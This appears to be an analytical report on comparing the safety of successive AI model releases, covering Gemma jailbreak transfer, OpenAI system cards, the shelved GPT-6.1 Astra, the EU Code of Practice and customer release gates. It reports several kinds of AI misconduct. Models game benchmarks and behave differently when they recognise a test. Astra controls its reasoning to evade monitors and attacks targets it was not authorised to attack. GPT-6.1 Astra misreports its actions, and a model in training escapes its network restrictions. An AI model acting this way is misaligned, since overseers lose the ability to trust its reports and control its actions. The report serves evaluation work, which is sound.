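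Attacks found on one generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time, so a test battery built by attacking the current release can make the next release look safer than it is. Attacks found on Gemma 2 succeeded 19.0% of the time on that model, but attacks found on other generations succeeded at most 6.7% of the time on Gemma 3. A battery of Gemma 2 attacks would have made Gemma 3 look much safer than Gemma 2, although a new search found that Gemma 3 was more vulnerable. A fair comparison needs an equally thorough search against both models, or prompts that were not selected for their success on either.

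In Mitra's results, Gemma 3 gave harmful answers to the 400 starting requests about twice as often as Gemma 2, without any search. This contradicts his argument that static benchmarks would miss the rise entirely. A fixed set of prompts is therefore still useful for comparing releases, as long as the developer also searches for new attacks on each candidate.

### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves more safely when a prompt looks like a test, it will behave less safely with users than its test results suggest, and adding more test prompts of the same kind won't reveal the difference. Repeatedly choosing releases with the same tests could unintentionally encourage this, because a candidate that refuses only familiar test prompts scores as well as one that refuses harmful requests in general.

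In automated programming, *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) found that language models repeatedly rewriting a program to improve its benchmark score exploited the particular test configurations, although nobody had asked them to cheat. Running the programs on new configurations revealed this. The same risk arises if a developer lets an AI agent tune a safety training run against a fixed battery of tests.

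*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten classifiers that screen for harmful requests on both public and newly written prompts. The best overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests that the public prompts had leaked into training. The comparison can't establish that, because only 145 prompts were new and many used business or research settings that the public ones lacked. In addition, at least 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a classifier that lets too many harmful prompts through would do worse on the new set even without a leak.

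A better check is to reword each test prompt without changing the request, and compare the results. This can expose items the model has memorised. It won't expose a model that recognises tests by their general style, because the reworded prompts may share that style. To detect that, the developer needs to run prompts modelled on real user requests through the same software that users use.

### Renewing the battery without losing the comparison

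When a developer replaces a test battery, any change in the score could come from the new prompts instead of the model. Suppose the reference release failed 2.0% of the old battery, and the candidate fails 5.4% of a harder new one. The failure rate appears to have risen by 3.4 points. If the developer also runs the reference release on the new battery and it fails 5.0%, the measured increase is 0.4 points. The developer also needs to run the fixed early reference on the new battery, because its limit was set using the old prompts.

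Adding three points to every old score would be unreliable because harder prompts may affect some models more than others. Running both test batteries on several old releases shows whether the score difference is consistent across them.

Keeping some of the old items also helps the developer check whether they have influenced development. Suppose the reference release fails 2% of the old items and 5% of the new ones, while the candidate fails 1% of the old and 6% of the new. The candidate has improved on the old items but worsened on the new ones, which suggests such an influence. If there are enough items to rule out chance, the developer should retire the old ones and base the decision on the new ones.

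A change of judge or scoring rule can reverse a comparison in the same way. The first version of Mitra's paper counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, while the second counts only harmful answers. Comparing Gemma 2's score under the old rule (45.5%) with Gemma 3's under the new one (33.7%) would suggest an improvement of about 12 points. But when both models are scored by the same rule, Gemma 3 is worse, by 23 points under the old rule and 15 under the new one. Mitra reports both rates and also had a larger judge model review 46 of the answers labelled harmful. It confirmed 34 of them.

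Such comparisons require the developer to archive each release's weights, serving software and sampling settings along with its responses. The developer can rescore stored responses with a new judge, but has to run the old model to test it on new prompts.

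## How developers and regulators compare a new model with its predecessor

When AI developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, which reports on its safety tests and safeguards. If the card also gives the previous model's scores, outsiders can see which results got worse. OpenAI publishes these reports for small updates as well as new generations, and its *Deployment safety* page lists two documents for updates made in October 2026 alone.

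### An update released with three known regressions

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI began replacing GPT-5.5 Instant, its model for everyday ChatGPT conversations, with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for that update, compares the new versions with the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant and also lists older versions. The table shows some of the report's scores for Sol, converted into rates of unsafe responses. The last two rows come from long conversations with a simulated user, and the others come from difficult prompts based on real conversations.

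| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Change since June, in points | Significant, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 20.3% | 17.3% | 23.5% | +6.2 | Yes |
| Sexual content | 1.1% | 3.0% | 8.6% | +5.6 | Yes |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.9% | 6.1% | 7.8% | +1.7 | No |
| Extremism | 5.7% | 5.7% | 9.4% | +3.7 | No |
| Hate | 0.0% | 3.5% | 1.8% | −1.7 | No |
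| Self-harm, long conversations | 14.8% | 3.3% | 9.9% | +6.6 | Yes |
| Emotional reliance, long conversations | 1.2% | 1.1% | 3.9% | +2.8 | No |

OpenAI chose the prompts because earlier models had handled them badly, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The tests also leave out the filters and other safeguards that ChatGPT adds to the model.

The company gave different reasons for accepting each regression. For sexual content, it relied on an additional safeguard meant to stop graphic erotic material from reaching users. It restricts both gore and sexual content further for users it believes are under 18, but it named no extra protection against gore for adults. For self-harm, it said that online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and that it would investigate why their results differed from the test's. It gave no figures for the experiments,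 so outsiders can't tell how small an increase the experiments could have detected.

OpenAI describes two models as comparable when the difference between them isn't statistically significant. A small test is less likely to find a significant difference, and the extremism set appears to be very small. The scores of all six models in OpenAI's comparison are consistent with three, four or five failures out of 53 prompts. If the set does have 53 prompts, Sol failed two more than its predecessor. Even if the models disagreed only on those two, the 95% upper limit on the increase in failure rate would be about 8 percentage points.

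The results for users under 18 raise the same concern. OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences on these tests, even though the share of safe responses to prompts about eating disorders rose from 63.5% to 80.8%. If the statement covers that result, the test could also miss a 17-point drop. OpenAI may have meant only the categories that changed little.

The verdict also depends on which earlier model is the reference. Sol was worse than the June model on self-harm but better than the May model. For sexual content involving minors, the unsafe rate rose in both steps, by 6.9 points in total. That total is larger than the rise for gore that OpenAI called significant, but OpenAI tested only the second step, a rise of 1.7 points. If the full rise is real, it is a gradual loss that comparison with a fixed earlier model would catch. OpenAI has sometimes used more than one reference.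 In November 2025, it reported that GPT-5.1 Instant was slightly worse on mental health than the October version of GPT-5 Instant but better than the August version.

### GPT-6 and the choice of tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a much larger change. It compares GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that Astra did as well or better across the safety evaluations, except for a drop in its score on hateful images that was not statistically significant. On 22 September, OpenAI added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model.

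| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisted known attacks seeking high-risk biological help (95% interval) | 5.8% (3.6 to 8.1) | 85.8% (81.8 to 88.9) | 97.3% (95.6 to 98.7) |
| Tried to exploit a planted target outside its assigned task | 59.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Followed unauthorised instructions found on a message board | 52% | 11% | 0% |
| Controlled its written reasoning as instructed | 16.1% | 23.2% | 60.9% |
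| Showed awareness of being tested in its written reasoning | 2.56% | 4.76% | 8.83% |

The confidence intervals in the first row account only for sampling error. OpenAI built this test with attacks designed to defeat earlier models and acknowledges that those models were bound to score badly. The difference therefore overstates how much harder the new models are to attack. A second test is fairer because its simulated attackers adapt to each model over several turns. The GPT-6 models also did better on that test, although OpenAI notes that some of the high scores for GPT-6 Luna, the smallest, may come from refusing more requests in general.

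The fourth row records a change for the worse. OpenAI monitors the reasoning that its models write before they answer, and a model that can control this text is better able to hide misconduct. Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when researchers told it to sabotage a task. OpenAI still released it, arguing that this evidence came mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. OpenAI also began monitoring all of Astra's external use of tools for misaligned behaviour.

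The fifth row affects how far the other scores can be trusted, since a model may behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI checked this in a simulation of its own employees' coding work. Over 50,319 tasks, GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if no task was flagged for both models, a fall that large would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. When OpenAI removed every task on which any of three models had mentioned being tested, GPT-6 Sol still had about 37% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This check can't remove cases where a model recognised the test without writing it down.

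OpenAI improved some of these tests between 3 and 22 September and reran the older models on the new versions. GPT-5.6 Sol was meant to be the same model in both runs, but its rate of trying to get around a blocked command rose from 5% to 7.3%, so the 5% figure was no longer a valid baseline.

A lower score may also not mean that a model is less safe. GPT-6 Sol dropped by 3.8 points on HealthBench, a test of the quality and safety of health advice, and by 3.0 points on its harder version. OpenAI attributes this to the length of the model's answers, which were about 45% shorter on HealthBench and so covered fewer of the details that earn points. The model's score on HealthBench Professional, which uses clinicians' questions, was almost unchanged. Whether the lost details matter depends on what they were, which a total score doesn't show.

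OpenAI and an outside tester got opposite results when they tested whether Astra stays within authorised limits. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulated hacking tasks run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Astra completed an unauthorised attack on a software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes continued after being told that unlisted targets were off limits.

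The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and noted that Astra may have detected that the environment was simulated. Astra is also better at hacking, so it may finish more of the attacks it starts. Still, a developer would have recorded a regression of 23 points using only these scenarios and an improvement of almost 60 using only OpenAI's planted targets.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

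OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but shelved it in late September. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

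Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model was also less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. The two changes may be connected, because training that rewards a model for pushing through obstacles can also teach it to push through restrictions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said balancing the two remained difficult.

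Jain explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users what it had done. The published accounts of the decision don't include the scores, the number of tests or the level of the bar. It is also unclear from them whether the bar is a fixed standard or a limit on how much worse a model may be than its predecessor. The decision is equally consistent with a rule that sets separate limits, so that greater persistence can't make up for a loss of honesty, and with a case-by-case judgement by senior staff.

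On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training and other work with its most capable models. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model that reached the chatbot was not GPT-6.1 Astra, but the incident may have made OpenAI less willing to accept a similar regression. Unlike the 2025 GPT-4o update, which OpenAI had to withdraw from users, GPT-6.1 Astra failed before its public release.

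Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that later GPT-6 versions will use the same base model as Astra. OpenAI planned to look for the cause of the problems and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour, which suggests that it expected further training to repair the regression. It also kept releasing other models with the same version number. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* announces a cheaper model and mentions a GPT-6.1 Sol.

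On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. The article describes better performance on professional work but gives no results for scope or honesty, so it doesn't establish whether OpenAI fixed the regression. A test of that should compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, the version users already had, because the new model could improve on the shelved one and still be worse than GPT-6 Astra.

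None of OpenAI's comparisons described here includes a numerical tolerance or shows why the company accepted three significant regressions in August but refused GPT-6.1 Astra in September. OpenAI's description of Astra's alignment training mentions worked examples of its behaviour rules and penalties for cheating and unauthorised actions, but not constrained or projected updates. This is weak evidence of what developers do, because OpenAI is one company and developers may set numerical limits or use such updates without saying so publicly.

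### The European test for "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 includes a rule for comparing models. Companies can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models and their "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. For each of these risks, a provider may argue that a new model is similarly safe to or safer than a reference model.

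The reference model must have been on the market before the chapter's publication or have passed the code's full risk assessment. The provider must also know enough about its design, behaviour and safeguards to make the comparison. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
2. On relevant benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference, apart from a negligible margin of error.
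3. The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

A provider that meets these conditions doesn't have to arrange the independent outside evaluation that the code would otherwise require for that risk. This could save a lot of work on small updates. A new flagship model would often fail the second condition, because its score on hacking or biology tests is likely to rise.

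The code sets no numerical limit for a "negligible" margin, so a provider using a small benchmark could overlook a real increase. A non-inferiority test with a stated tolerance would prevent this.

The second condition is also poorly suited to regressions caused by fine-tuning. Benchmarks for these risks mostly measure what a model can do, and a lower score counts as safer. Training Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca made it much less safe but also slightly lowered its exam score, so a provider relying on such benchmarks would find the retrained model no more dangerous than the original. Only the third condition would exclude the retrained model, and only if the provider had also tested refusals.

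### Checks by companies that use other firms' models

A company that builds its product on another firm's model faces the same problem with less information. The provider can change the model without changing its name, and the provider's safety tests don't cover the requirements of each customer's software. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. It also cites a 2025 fault in Anthropic's service that misrouted up to 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4.

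One proposal is for customers to run their own release gate, in three parts. A production contract lists what the model must do, with a measurable threshold for each requirement. A set of test prompts, grouped by type of risk, measures each requirement separately. A compatibility gate compares the results with the thresholds and triggers a review if any group falls short. The customer can then change its prompts, revise its software or switch to a fallback.

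One example is an assistant that writes code for business systems. Its database code must pass more than 95% of tests, all of its structured output must have the correct format, and none of its code may break the security rules. These standards are fixed and don't limit regression, so a new model could be much worse than its predecessor and still pass if the predecessor had been well above them.

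Chishti and colleagues tried the approach on seven of Anthropic's Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts about login functions, data checking and structured output, and ran each one three to five times by hand through the web interface. Login and database functions stayed stable across models, but structured output changed more often. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that involved processing items, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt required Python.

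Some of these changes would be regressions for a customer but not for the developer. Given a prompt with missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced the requested output, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned an empty result because of security concerns. The developer might consider this more careful, but it could break a customer's program that expects the data.

The trial is too small to show how well such a gate works. The team acknowledges that it chose its thresholds by intuition, and it compared small models with large ones as well as successive versions. Each group covers a third of 25 prompts, each run five times, for about 40 responses. Even if 40 independent responses contained no security violations, the true violation rate could be as high as 7%. Requiring perfect formatting is too strict for a test of this size, since a model that gets the format right 99% of the time would fail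 about a third of the time.

Chishti and colleagues conclude that testing by category can reveal regressions that an overall score would hide. That is plausible, but they report no overall score for comparison. They also describe a database function from Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed a security-related test the next, which they take as a sign that Anthropic had made an unannounced change. Random variation is just as likely an explanation, because their repeated runs of the same prompt sometimes passed and sometimes failed.

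A customer can hold back an update that fails its tests only while the provider still offers the old version. If the provider replaces the model without notice, the customer can discover a regression only after users have been exposed to it, and will need another model ready to switch to.
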